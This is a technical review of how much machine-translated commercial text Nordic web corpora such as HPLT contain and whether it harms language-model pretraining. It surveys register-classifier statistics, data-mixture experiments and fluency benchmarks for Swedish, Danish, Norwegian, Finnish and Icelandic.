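The classifier's average score over the five languages was 77% in the standard setup and 79% when it was trained only on documents that belonged to a single class. In the standard setup, it scored 81% for Swedish and 79% for Finnish. It scored 65% for Norwegian, which had no training examples and a small test set of 133 documents. Danish and Icelandic were not tested.

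These scores pool all labels, so common classes such as news reports dominate them. When every class has equal weight, the standard average falls to 71%. Machine-translated text was among the classes with the highest scores, but the Finnish examples had obvious errors. A classifier that learns from obvious errors will probably miss a smooth translation for the same reason the readers did.

Some pages are also hard for anyone to classify. Henriksson and colleagues used another program to find documents with uncertain labels, which made up 24% of the collection. Without them, F1 was around 90%. One of the uncertain documents clearly tried to persuade people to give up meat on Mondays, but it wasn't selling anything.

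Oepen and colleagues used a retrained version of the classifier to label HPLT 3.0 in 104 languages. In Danish, it labelled 33% of documents as informational persuasion and 24% as narrative, the class that includes news. The shares were 32% and 27% in Dutch, 31% and 27% in German, and 37% and 27% in Czech. Across the larger European languages, persuasive text was at least as common as narrative text, and descriptions with intent to sell were prominent within the persuasive text. Danish is the only Nordic language for which they list these shares.

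The Danish 33% is almost three times the 12% that readers found in the Finnish collection. The way a corpus is built also affects these shares, so the gap alone doesn't show that Danish is more commercial than Finnish, or that the web has become so much more commercial since the Finnish pages went online. In HPLT 2.0, blog posts and encyclopedia articles were the most frequent narrower classes. Oepen and colleagues think this changed in HPLT 3.0 because it removes duplicates across crawls, whereas HPLT 2.0 kept a copy of the same blog post or Wikipedia article from each crawl. Removing those copies raises the share of everything else, including sales pages.

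Web addresses hint at how much Danish text foreign sites could supply. About 75% of Danish documents come from .dk addresses and 74% of Icelandic documents from .is addresses, compared with 57% of German documents from .de addresses. The Danish pages of a foreign shop's .com catalogue fall in the remaining quarter, so such catalogues can't make up most of the Danish corpus. However, a foreign seller can also register a .dk address, just as Amazon has a .se address for Sweden.

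### The most frequent phrases

Oepen and colleagues used a program to list the five most common phrases of each length from one to five words, leaving out phrases that begin or end with a function word such as "and". This count is cruder than the register shares, but in the Nordic languages it turned up a striking number of phrases about sex and dating, which the register shares don't show.

| Language | Phrase | Occurrences |
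|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Bokmål | sex | 67 million |
| Norwegian Bokmål | dating | 56 million |
| Finnish | porno | 55 million |
| Finnish | sex | 40 million |
| Finnish | eroottinen hieronta (erotic massage) | 8 million |
| Swedish | video porno | 23 million |
| Swedish | erotisk massage | 16 million |
| Swedish | escort tjejer (escort girls) | 10 million |
| Icelandic | kynlíf (sex) | 7 million |
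| Icelandic | vændiskonur (prostitutes) | 7 million |
| Icelandic | klám (porn) | 6 million |
| Danish | sex massage | 7 million |
| Danish | body to body massage | 0.9 million |

The Icelandic word for prostitutes occurs about 17 times for each of Iceland's roughly 400,000 inhabitants, so Icelanders are unlikely to have written most of those occurrences.

Several of the phrases seem to come from other languages. The normal Swedish word for porn is *porr*, and *video porno* has the word order of Spanish or Italian. "Erotic massage" appears in the Swedish, Finnish and Dutch lists, as it would if a network published the same advertisements in many languages. These patterns suggest machine-translated commercial text but don't prove it, because a spammer can also write a separate keyword list for each language.

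The figures are counts of occurrences, so a few pages can add a great many. Readers marked 2–4% of Finnish documents as pornographic, and 3% of the corpus's 49 million documents is about 1.5 million. If all 55 million occurrences of *porno* were on those pages, each would contain the word about 37 times on average. The same calculation for *sex* in Norwegian gives about 40. These averages are far too high for ordinary prose but normal for a page of links and keywords, so a few percent of the documents could be enough to put these words at the top of the list.

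### "Machine-translated" English

The register classifier also has a label for machine translation, which gives a partial count of translated pages. Burchell and colleagues reported that 3.3% of English documents in HPLT 2.0 had this label, at a score threshold of 0.4. That figure excludes pages with several labels, which made up another 23.6%, and pages that the pipeline had already removed because of translation tags in their HTML.

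However, none of the 47,853 documents in the English collection has that label. Henriksson and colleagues suggest this is because English is more often the source of translations than the target, but the English annotators also didn't have the label as an option. The classifier can only have learned the class from the other four languages.

The classifier may recognise machine translations in English to some extent. When Henriksson and colleagues left a language out of training, most classes scored only slightly lower in that language. But the English test documents contain no labelled machine translations, so they can't be used to check this class. Training may even have led the classifier to avoid the label in English, since about a fifth of its training examples were English and none had that label. On the other hand, the Finnish class also included machine-generated text, so some of the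 flagged English pages may be generated spam rather than translations.

If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary English pages, those errors alone would produce the published figure. Someone would have to read a few hundred flagged pages to check whether this happened.

### Correcting a flagged share

The same problem affects any classifier, and rearranging the formula for human readers' errors gives a correction. If a classifier flags a share *q* of all documents, including a share *s* of the translated ones (its sensitivity, another word for recall) and a share *f* of the rest, the true share *p* of translated documents is

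*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Statisticians usually report specificity, which is 1 − *f*, the share of other documents that the classifier correctly leaves alone.

All figures in the following example are invented. A classifier flags 8% of a Danish corpus as machine translated, and its sensitivity is 70%.

| Specificity | True share of translated documents | Share of flagged documents that really are translated |
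|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.1% | 89% |
| 97% | 7.5% | 65% |
| 95% | 4.6% | 40% |
| 93% | 1.6% | 14% |

If the classifier's specificity is 97%, the true share of translations is close to the flagged share, because the translations it misses nearly balance its false alarms. At 93%, the true share is a fifth of the flagged share. At 92%, false alarms would produce the whole flagged share even if the corpus contained no translations.

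Sensitivity affects the estimate less than specificity does, because most pages are not translated and so there are more chances for false alarms than for missed translations. With specificity fixed at 97%, raising sensitivity from 50% to 90% lowers the estimated true share from 10.6% to 5.7%.

The correction requires a good estimate of the classifier's specificity on the corpus being studied. Suppose researchers check 500 untranslated Danish pages and the classifier wrongly flags 15 of them, or 3%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1.5% to 4.5%, so the true share could be from 5.3% to 9.5%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right. An F1 score of 79% can't replace this test because it pools 25 classes, doesn't count the pages that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, and was measured in other languages.

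### How much of the translated text is commercial?

Most counts measure either translated text or commercial text, but the two shares together set bounds on how much text is both. If a share *A* of documents is commercial and a share *B* is machine translated, the share that is both is at least *A* + *B* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *A* and *B*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of documents are commercial and 8% are machine translated. The share that is both could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the translated pages are commercial, to 8%, if all of them are. The lower limit rises above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 100%, which won't happen in a normal web corpus.

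Multiplying the two shares gives the share of pages that are both translated and commercial only if translated pages are as likely to be commercial as other pages, and there is no reason to expect this. The overlap would be 2.4% if they were equally likely and 4.4% if translated pages were twice as likely. If most translated pages were non-commercial articles, such as tips for boat owners, it could be under 1%.

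The only way to narrow the range is to check each document for both properties. HPLT 3.0 labels each document by register, so anyone who downloads the Danish part could count the pages labelled both "machine-translated" and "description with intent to sell". This count would be useful and take little work, but it would need correcting. Shop pages are full of English brand names, attribute lists and sentence fragments, so the classifier may well mislabel untranslated shop pages as machine-translated more often than it mislabels news. If, hypothetically, shop pages made up 30% of a corpus and the classifier wrongly labelled 10% of them as machine-translated, these errors alone would put 3% of the corpus into the overlap.

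### Ranges for the Nordic languages

The whole-corpus counts don't narrow the estimate for Finnish. The best-supported range still comes from the hand-labelled samples, in which machine-translated commerce text made up from almost none to about a tenth of documents, counting only translations bad enough to recognise.

For Norwegian Bokmål, the range is 0–7%, where 7% is the upper end of the HPLT readers' interval for unnatural text. This range is less well supported than the Finnish one because there is no second sample of any size to compare it with.

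There is no useful range for Danish. The 33% figure for persuasive text would be an upper limit if the classifier were reliable in Danish, which nobody has tested, and if it labelled every translated shop page as persuasive. It may label the worst of these pages only as machine translated.

The evidence does not support a range for how much machine-translated commercial text there is in Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese or Nynorsk web data. The frequent phrases show that the Swedish and Icelandic corpora contain a lot of commercial sex spam, but not how many documents contain it or how many of those were machine-translated.

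## Experiments that vary the training text

To test whether machine-translated shop pages harm a language model, researchers train several models that differ only in their training text and give them all the same tests. Even an exact count of the pages wouldn't show whether they cause harm.

### One register per model

The experiment closest to this subject used English text. For *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues took the English part of HPLT 2.0, which the register classifier had already labelled, and trained a separate model on each of the nine main registers. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and processed about 100 billion tokens. The lyrics and poems register has only 20 billion tokens, so its model went through the same text about five times. The team trained one more model on a random sample of the whole corpus. They used a version of HPLT 2.0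 without the final cleaning step, because cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others.

The models then answered multiple-choice questions from nine benchmarks, which cover school science, general knowledge, physical and social common sense, and choosing the right ending for a text. Random guessing would average about 31%, because the questions have two to five answer choices.

| Training text | Accuracy after 2 billion tokens | Accuracy at the end |
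|---|---|---|
| Lyrical | 32.3% | 35.8% |
| Machine translation | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| Informational persuasion | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Spoken | 34.1% | 42.2% |
| Interactive discussion | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| Informational description | 34.5% | 43.7% |
| Narrative | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| How-to and instructions | 35.1% | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 34.3% | 44.7% |
| Unfiltered mix | 34.2% | 45.7% |
| Best combination of registers | 35.2% | 47.5% |

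The models began with similar scores, but the bottom three learned much less from the remaining text. The model trained on the unfiltered mix ended about 15 points above guessing, the persuasion model 8 and the machine-translation model 6.5. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the bottom three all did worse than guessing. This is possible because ARC Challenge includes only questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong, so a model that relies on which words often occur together tends to pick a wrong answer.

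The unfiltered mix beat every main register, but its lead depends on how the scores are averaged. Myntti and colleagues counted MMLU, one of the nine benchmarks, as a single test, while their evaluation software counts each of its 57 subjects separately. Under the software's average, informational description scores higher than the mix (33.4% against 32.8%), and machine translation scores slightly higher than persuasion. The bottom three registers are the same under both averages.

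It is less clear what the machine-translation model learned from, because the classifier's machine-translation label is untested in English. The persuasion model's text included well-written advertisements and shop pages. No model used text that was both translated and promotional. The opinion register, which includes reviews, produced one of the best models, so text about products isn't necessarily poor training material.

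All nine tests are also multiple-choice and in English, so they don't measure how well a model writes, which values it expresses, or how it performs in Danish or Swedish. Poor text might also harm larger models less.

No developer trains a model on advertisements alone, and the results also can't be scaled down in proportion to predict the effect of a smaller share of machine-translated text. Models trained on each of the four ingredients of the best combination scored between 44.7% and 46.5%, and 45.3% on average, but the model trained on the combination scored 47.5%. The effect of one kind of text depends on what else is in the corpus. Including 10% machine translation in a corpus could therefore lower a model's score by much less than a tenth of the 8-point gap between the machine-translation model and the mix, or even raise it a little.

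Myntti and colleagues tested one realistic proportion of text from a different register, forum discussions. When they added it as a sixth equal part to a five-part mixture, the score fell from 47.2% to 46.4%. They did only one training run per mixture, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

### When quality mattered less than expected

Two earlier studies gave developers some reason not to worry about bad text. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022) describes a Basque corpus that researchers collected from websites with good content. It was about the same size as the Basque parts of mC4 and CC100, another Common Crawl collection, and was of higher quality in a manual audit. But models trained on it did no better on tests of language understanding. The amount of text and the range of topics seemed to matter more than quality.

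*Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) compared human ratings of samples from web corpora in 11 European languages with the performance of models trained on the corpora in five of those languages. Models trained on CC100 performed best, although other corpora had received better ratings.

Web corpora differ in many ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of machine translation. The Basque study also left open whether quality matters more when a model generates text.

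More recent work makes an even stronger case against filtering, but only for developers with a lot of computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text, the strictest of which kept 2% of it. They trained models of different sizes on the raw text and each filtered version, for different lengths of time, and measured how well the models predicted good English text. Small models did better when trained on the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text, after further training on the filtered versions had stopped helping.

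Mohri and colleagues also added junk on purpose, in one test using web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. This hurt a model with 15 million parameters at every amount tested. A model with 330 million parameters ended up better with the shuffled documents than without, except at the largest amount, where it had not yet caught up when training stopped. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model can apparently learn that without learning to write in random order.

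The amount of training needed before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text began to outperform a standard filtered version after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over 10 billion. For 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that this would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Danish and Finnish crawls are hundreds of times smaller than English ones, so developers working in those languages might reach that point much sooner.

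This may well not apply to machine-translated shop pages. Only 28% of the raw text passed the English filter, so most of what the filters removed was probably in other languages. A model can easily learn to treat such text, or shuffled text, separately from normal English. The benefit disappears when the model can't tell the difference. Mohri and colleagues found that a model trained with shuffled documents lost its advantage on the first word of a document, where it can't yet tell whether the text is shuffled. They do expect harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as repeated statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. The "jacket for feathers" is a similar error, because most of the page around it is normal Swedish.

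Random noise is a poor substitute for bad translations for the same reason. According to *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), making 5% of the training text random raised a model's prediction error by only 0.2%, and training didn't collapse even at 20%. By contrast, the paper predicts that longer training on low-quality text will make a model worse.

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) studies noise closer to commerce text. Its noisy sample of English web pages contained many templated listings, boilerplate for search engines and fragments of advertising. According to the paper, such pages have plenty of regular patterns, but few that help a model with other text. If so, even a perfectly translated product catalogue would mostly waste training time.

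### When translated text helped

Some researchers deliberately translate training text into languages that have too little of it, and their models often do well. In *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (2024), small models trained on web pages translated between English and Indian languages did 3.6% worse on understanding tasks and 1.5% worse on generation tasks than models trained on clean original text. Filtering the translations helped, as did further training on a tenth as much clean text.

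Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translating about 100 billion tokens of English educational web pages into nine languages, including French, German, Indonesian and Welsh. They used a small version of a program that translates one sentence at a time, to test whether rough translations would be good enough. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the English pages and the translations, averaged 43.8% on reasoning tests in the nine languages. Google's Gemma, with twice as many parameters, scored the same, and Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 40.4%.

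However, the model averaged only 65.1% on questions about French grammar and vocabulary, the lowest score of any model in the comparison. It also scored 48.8%, no better than guessing, on a two-choice Indonesian test that native speakers had written about local situations.

Wang and colleagues then trained the model on another 90 billion tokens, about half of them ordinary web text. Its French score rose to 74.8% and its Indonesian score to 57.6%, while its average on the reasoning tests rose by only 0.9 points. The French percentages are consistent with two tests of 119 questions each, so the French improvement comes to 23 more correct answers out of 238. The researchers did not train a comparison model on another 90 billion tokens of translations alone. But the first model had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly all translated, so 90 billion more would be unlikely to raise the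 scores this much.

The largest experiment with Nordic languages shows the same split. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They trained models on the translations and compared them with models trained on HPLT 2.0. On standard benchmarks in Danish, Swedish, Dutch, Italian and Portuguese, the models trained on translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the score the HPLT models reached after 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher.

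In Norwegian, which has more tests written by native speakers, models trained on HPLT text did better over the whole test collection than models trained on translations. They were better at completing Norwegian idioms and at answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk. The models trained on translations did better on Norwegian versions of two standard English tests.

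Many standard benchmarks are translated from English, which may favour models trained on translated text. Idahl and colleagues found that, for most benchmarks, the documents most similar to the questions came more often from the translated corpus than from HPLT. They call HPLT 2.0 native data, but HPLT's own inspection found unnatural text in it. The experiment therefore compares careful translations of good pages with ordinary web text that includes some bad translations.

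### Why translated text can help or hurt

Myntti and Idahl both trained models of about the same size on 100 billion tokens and compared them with models trained on HPLT 2.0. Training on text that Myntti's classifier labelled as machine translation gave a score 18% below the comparison model's, while training on Idahl's translations gave one 15% above. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the languages and benchmarks differed, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

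The choice of source text is the most likely explanation. Idahl and colleagues translated the English pages that a quality classifier had rated highest, and they write that this selection alone could account for the whole gain. Publishers of machine-translated commerce text start from product listings and advertisements. Better translation makes a listing easier to read, but it doesn't add the explanations that an educational page contains.

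Translation quality matters too, although multiple-choice tests hardly show it. When Wang and colleagues translated the training text with a general language model instead of their sentence-by-sentence program, the score in four languages was 47.2% rather than 46.7%. Idahl and colleagues trained Swedish models on the output of three translation systems and couldn't tell the models apart on standard benchmarks. But when the models had to continue sentences in five languages, including Swedish and Finnish, another language model judged the results and preferred the models trained on better translations.

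That judge rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as the HPLT models. But in blind comparisons, human readers more often preferred the HPLT model in Danish, Swedish and Finnish, and the translation-trained model in Bokmål. These results are preliminary because they rest on only 482 votes, half of them on Swedish text.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, tested the effect of translation more directly, but with text translated into English rather than from it. She trained small English models on web pages that a language model had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of original English. She measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A perplexity of 15 means that the next token is about as hard to predict as a choice between 15 equally likely ones. She also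 measured how often a model preferred a correct English sentence to an incorrect one.

| Source of the training text (1 GB) | Perplexity on English web text | Correct sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 15.3 | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 21.0 | 74.4% |
| Translated from Icelandic | 22.0 | 73.4% |
| Translated from Czech | 22.3 | 73.3% |

Translation affected the models' grammar only slightly but made their predictions much worse. Part of the perplexity gap must come from the topics, since Swedish and English web pages cover different subjects. The English model also had the advantage of training on the collection that supplied the test text. The gap was smaller on news text, at 14.2 against 11.8 for Swedish.

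Across the 24 languages, models predicted English better when the translation program was better at the source language. Grammar scores depended instead on how similar the source language's grammar was to that of English. If this also holds in the other direction, translations from English should harm a model's grammar less in Danish or Swedish than in Finnish, whose grammar differs much more from that of English. Kunz expects the overall effects to be worse for translations into smaller languages, because translation programs usually work best when translating into English.

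The text used at the end of training also matters. Both Wang's model and the small Indian-language models improved after further training on original text or ordinary web text. In a web corpus, translated shop pages are usually mixed in throughout, but many developers finish pretraining on selected text. This could repair some of the damage if the selection contains enough good text in the language.

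### Experiments with different doses

Very few experiments have varied the share of translated text step by step, and the clearest one is in German, which has far more web text than any Nordic language. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) translated a high-quality English corpus into German. They then continued training a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens, varying the share of translated German between 0% and 20%. The rest was English from the original corpus.

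| Share of translated German | Average on four German tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45.4% |
| 5% | 47.9% |
| 10% | 48.5% |
| 15% | 48.9% |
| 20% | 49.9% |

More than half of the improvement came from the first 5%, about 600 million tokens. With 20% German, the average score on the English versions of the tests was 66.6%, compared with 66.3% with no German.

The translations replaced English text, so the models trained on more translated German were also trained on more German overall. The translations used were also the ones in the corpus with the highest automatic quality scores. The result therefore doesn't show that a German corpus gets better as its share of translations rises.

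In a separate experiment, Kraus and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on either translated German or German web text. Models trained on the unfiltered translations scored 38.7% on average, compared with 38.3% for the German part of FineWeb2 and 40.2% for the translations with the worst removed. Each figure has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so these differences may be due to chance.

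*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) made a similar comparison for Indian languages. Models trained on three mixtures of ordinary web and PDF text scored between 61.7% and 62.1% on a test in those languages, and one trained only on a translated corpus scored 60.8%. The best-scoring mixture included some of the translated text, but the shares of its other sources had also changed, so the translations may not be the reason it scored highest.

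In both cases, researchers chose what to translate. No published experiment seems to have varied the share of machine-translated commercial text in a Nordic or other mid-resource language.

### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would train otherwise identical models on a Danish or Swedish corpus with 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% machine-translated commerce text. If each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 15% would be 15 billion tokens, the same as the earlier estimate for Amazon's Swedish store.

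Researchers would first need a corpus that contains almost no machine-translated commercial text. Text from known publishers would be safer than an ordinary web corpus, because nobody knows how much machine-translated commercial text a web corpus already contains. If it made up 10% of the web corpus, the four doses would really be 10%, 14.5%, 23.5% and 37%. For the added text, researchers could translate real English shop pages themselves, so that they know each page's source. At the speed that Idahl and colleagues report for one of their better translation systems, producing 30 billion tokens would take about 8,300 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), less than training a single model would take. Researchers could also produce a second set with an older, more literal program to test how much translation quality matters.

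The four doses alone would leave the cause of any damage unclear. A model trained on 30% shop pages is also trained on 30% less of the other text, and the shop pages are both translated and commercial. Three more models would help separate these effects.

| Model | Text from known publishers | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 billion tokens | None |
| 5% | 95 billion | 5 billion of machine-translated commerce text |
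| 15% | 85 billion | 15 billion of the same |
| 30% | 70 billion | 30 billion of the same |
| Shorter training | 70 billion | None |
| Original commerce | 70 billion | 30 billion of sales text written in the language |
| Translated articles | 70 billion | 30 billion of machine-translated non-commercial text |

If the 30% model did as well as the one with shorter training, the shop pages would only have wasted computing power, but if it did worse, they would have harmed the model. The last two models would show whether the harm came mainly from the commercial content or from the machine translation. There may not be 100 billion tokens of suitable Swedish text, but the researchers could repeat a smaller collection, as long as they repeated it equally often for every model.

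Each model would also need several training runs with different random starting points. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs that differ only in their starting point, two single runs would have to differ by about 1.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, but averages of three runs would need a difference of only 0.8. A dose of 5% may well have a smaller effect than that, so the tests should include measures that vary less, such as how well the models predict new text.

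Training each of the seven models three times would take 21 runs. Myntti and colleagues used 10,752 GPU-hours for each model of 1.7 billion parameters, so the whole experiment would need about 226,000. That is only about a tenth more than they used for the 19 models in their study. A second series with smaller models would need much less compute and would show whether the damage shrinks as models grow, as it did with shuffled English.

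Standard benchmarks would not be enough, since translated text can raise those scores while a model's use of idiom gets worse. The researchers should also measure how well each model predicts new text by native writers, separately for news, fiction and forum posts. Swedish is the more practical choice for the other tests, because several already exist. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) pairs sentences that sound translated with idiomatic alternatives, so researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to them. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) provides two more sets of Swedish sentences for testing idiom. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) covers facts that people mostly write about in Swedish. Native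 speakers should also read longer texts from each model without knowing how much translated text it was trained on.

Afterwards, every model should get the same final stretch of training on good Swedish text, followed by the same tests. If the 30% model caught up, developers could spend less effort removing every translated shop page and more collecting good text for the end of training.

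## Tests of how fluently models write Nordic languages

Until somebody runs that experiment, most of the evidence on fluency comes from tests of finished models. Fluency is hard to measure, and if a chatbot's Swedish sounds translated, machine-translated web pages are only one of several possible causes.

### Scoring a pair of sentences

Most fluency tests don't ask a model to write anything. They compare two nearly identical sentences, one correct and one faulty, and check which the model finds more probable. The invented jacket listing supplies a pair:

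> Nu kan du hålla dig torr hela dagen.
>
> Nu du kan hålla dig torr hela dagen.

A model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the probability of a sentence is the product of these. Suppose a model gives *kan* a 5% chance after *Nu*, and *du* a 30% chance after *Nu kan*. In the faulty sentence, it gives *du* a 0.5% chance after *Nu*, and *kan* a 5% chance after *Nu du*. If the remaining words are equally probable in both sentences, the correct sentence is 60 times as probable as the faulty one (0.05 × 0.30 against 0.005 × 0.05), so the model passes. Its score is the share of pairs it passes, and random guessing would score about 50%.

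The tests differ in where the faulty sentences come from. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, turned two existing Swedish collections into pairs. In ScaLA, a program swapped two neighbouring words, as in the jacket example, or deleted one. DaLAJ contains real mistakes from essays by learners of Swedish, and NoCoLA is a similar collection for Norwegian. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, generated more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages by changing a verb or participle so that it no longer agrees with its subject, as in "the boys walks".

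None of these tests would catch "the jacket for feathers", because the phrase is grammatical. Swedish and Danish verbs also have the same form for every subject, so MultiBLiMP can test agreement only on participles in these two languages. This probably explains why it has so few pairs for them.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model passed. A base model has only been pretrained, while a chat model has also been trained to follow instructions.

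| Model | Swedish (201 pairs) | Danish (50) | Finnish (2,570) | Icelandic (2,801) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 99.5 | 100 | 93.9 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 100 | 100 | 94.5 | 91.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, base | 99.5 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B, chat | 99.0 | 100 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B, base | 99.5 | 100 | 95.2 | 67.8 |
| Goldfish (one language each) | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 98.4 |

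Jumelet and colleagues list no score for Norwegian. All of these models are open and date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The strongest commercial models are hard to test this way because their makers rarely let outsiders see the probability of a whole sentence.

The Swedish and Danish pairs are too easy to separate the models, and OLMo's 90% in Danish comes from only five errors. Icelandic separates them much better. EuroLLM, a European model, did well in Finnish but poorly in Icelandic, which its developers did not train it on.

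The best Icelandic score on MultiBLiMP is from a Goldfish model with 125 million parameters, trained on about one gigabyte of Icelandic text. It scored higher than a Llama model more than 500 times its size. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test "fairly simple" because such small models do so well on it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model writes good Icelandic.

*BLiMPPI* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests a harder part of grammar, the use of words like "any" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question around them. Six models averaged 66.7% on its Icelandic pairs, compared with 86.4% on MultiBLiMP. However, there are only 47 of these pairs, and EuroLLM passed just three. Without EuroLLM, the averages are 78.7% and 90.1%.

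### Correct Swedish that sounds translated

A test for translationese needs two sentences that are both grammatical, or nearly so. Kunz and colleagues collected 600 lines of English subtitles that OPUS-MT, a small translation program, had translated into unnatural Swedish, and a native speaker wrote better versions. The program translated "Let's go" literally as *Låt oss gå*, where the native speaker preferred *Nu går vi* ("now we go"). It translated "dope" in "This dope watch" as narcotics, producing *Den här knarkklockan*.

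The researchers compared the sentences in each pair by average log-probability per token, because multiplying the token probabilities would favour the shorter sentence. They also used pairs from a popular book about English influence on Swedish, keeping only pairs of equal length in which the idiomatic version was clearly better. The table shows how often each model gave the idiomatic version the higher score.

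| Model | Subtitle pairs | Book pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8% | 56.7% |
| AI Sweden's version of Llama 3 8B | 56.7% | 81.3% |
| AI Sweden's version, chat | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 49.7% | 61.3% |
| EuroLLM 9B, chat | 51.0% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 58.3% | 59.9% |

AI Sweden, a national research centre, made its version of Llama by training the model further on Scandinavian text. This raised the result on the book pairs from 76 to 109 out of 134, but the chat version scored only 79.

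No model got far above 50% on the subtitle pairs. A test based on probability puts lively, idiomatic Swedish at a disadvantage, because translations tend to use common words and simple constructions, which are easy to predict. The scores therefore don't mean that the models would write *knarkklockan* themselves.

GPT-5, a leading model when the study began, translated the same 600 lines. A native speaker judged its version as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The researchers had picked lines that OPUS-MT got wrong, so GPT-5 would surely do better on ordinary text. In one of its more striking errors, it translated "I had an old bone to pick with you" as a garbled idiom about a horn in someone's side. The Swedish idiom is to have a goose to pluck with someone.

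Kunz also paired 479 Swedish idioms with faulty versions. Swedes compare apples and pears, for example, so the faulty version has apples and oranges. As models trained on more Swedish, their grammar scores levelled off while their idiom scores kept rising, especially in the largest model, with eight billion parameters. A model can therefore pass the grammar tests long before it has learned to write idiomatic Swedish.

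*SWEb* (Norlund, Isbister and colleagues, 2024) includes a cloze test that gives a model more options to choose from. It has 460 fill-in-the-blank questions from old Swedish university entrance exams. In one about fashion, the choices translate as "manner", "propriety", "ensemble" and "attire". A program inserts each choice and picks the one for which the model gives the whole passage the highest probability.

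Swedes wrote these exam questions for other Swedes, so the passages should be idiomatic. But most of the wrong answers have the wrong meaning, so a model can rule them out without knowing which phrases sound translated. Newer models may also have seen the old exams online. Norlund and colleagues tested only two small models of their own, and the two scored about the same.

### Why translated tests can reward translationese

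Suppose someone translates an English test into Swedish, and one of the correct answers becomes *Låt oss ta en titt* ("let us take a look"), where the book on English influence recommends *Kom så kollar vi*. A model trained on a lot of translated text will give the literal phrase a higher probability than a model trained mostly on good Swedish, which may choose a wrong answer with more natural wording. The first model then gets the higher score, although it may write worse Swedish.

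The advantage shrinks if all the answers are equally literal. Even then, a model used to translated text may follow the question more easily.

Translated tests also leave out topics that people mainly write about in their own language. On the questions about Sweden in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, models of eight or nine billion parameters with good coverage of Swedish did as well as a multilingual model with 27 billion.

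Test suites written by native speakers at least partly avoid these problems. In one task in NorEval, a Norwegian suite, the model supplies the missing last word of an idiom. EuroEval, which covers many European languages, has a multiple-choice version of this task, but a language model wrote the incorrect options. Most tasks in such suites measure knowledge or comprehension, so a model can answer them correctly even in clumsy Norwegian.

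### What native readers preferred

The most direct test is to have people read what models write. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) did this for Norwegian Bokmål in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, and their experiment also isolates one possible cause of bad output.

The researchers started with NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model that had already received extra training on Norwegian text, and turned it into a chatbot in two ways. They trained one version to imitate answers that a large translation model had translated from English. The other version generated its own answers in Norwegian, and a second model scored them by comparing them with the English originals. The researchers trained this version using those scores, without any translated answers. For comparison, they included Mistral Nemo, an ordinary multilingual chatbot from the same model family.

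Five native speakers compared pairs of the models' answers to 100 prompts. The version that learned from its own answers scored 67.5% against the one trained on translations, with ties counting as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so it won roughly 51 times and lost 16. Both versions easily beat Mistral Nemo, scoring 91.8% and 87.5%.

Translated instruction data therefore made the Norwegian less fluent, but the effect was much smaller than the difference in fluency between NorMistral and Mistral Nemo. Extra training on Norwegian text probably explains most of that difference, but other explanations are possible because Mistral has not published how it trained its chatbot.

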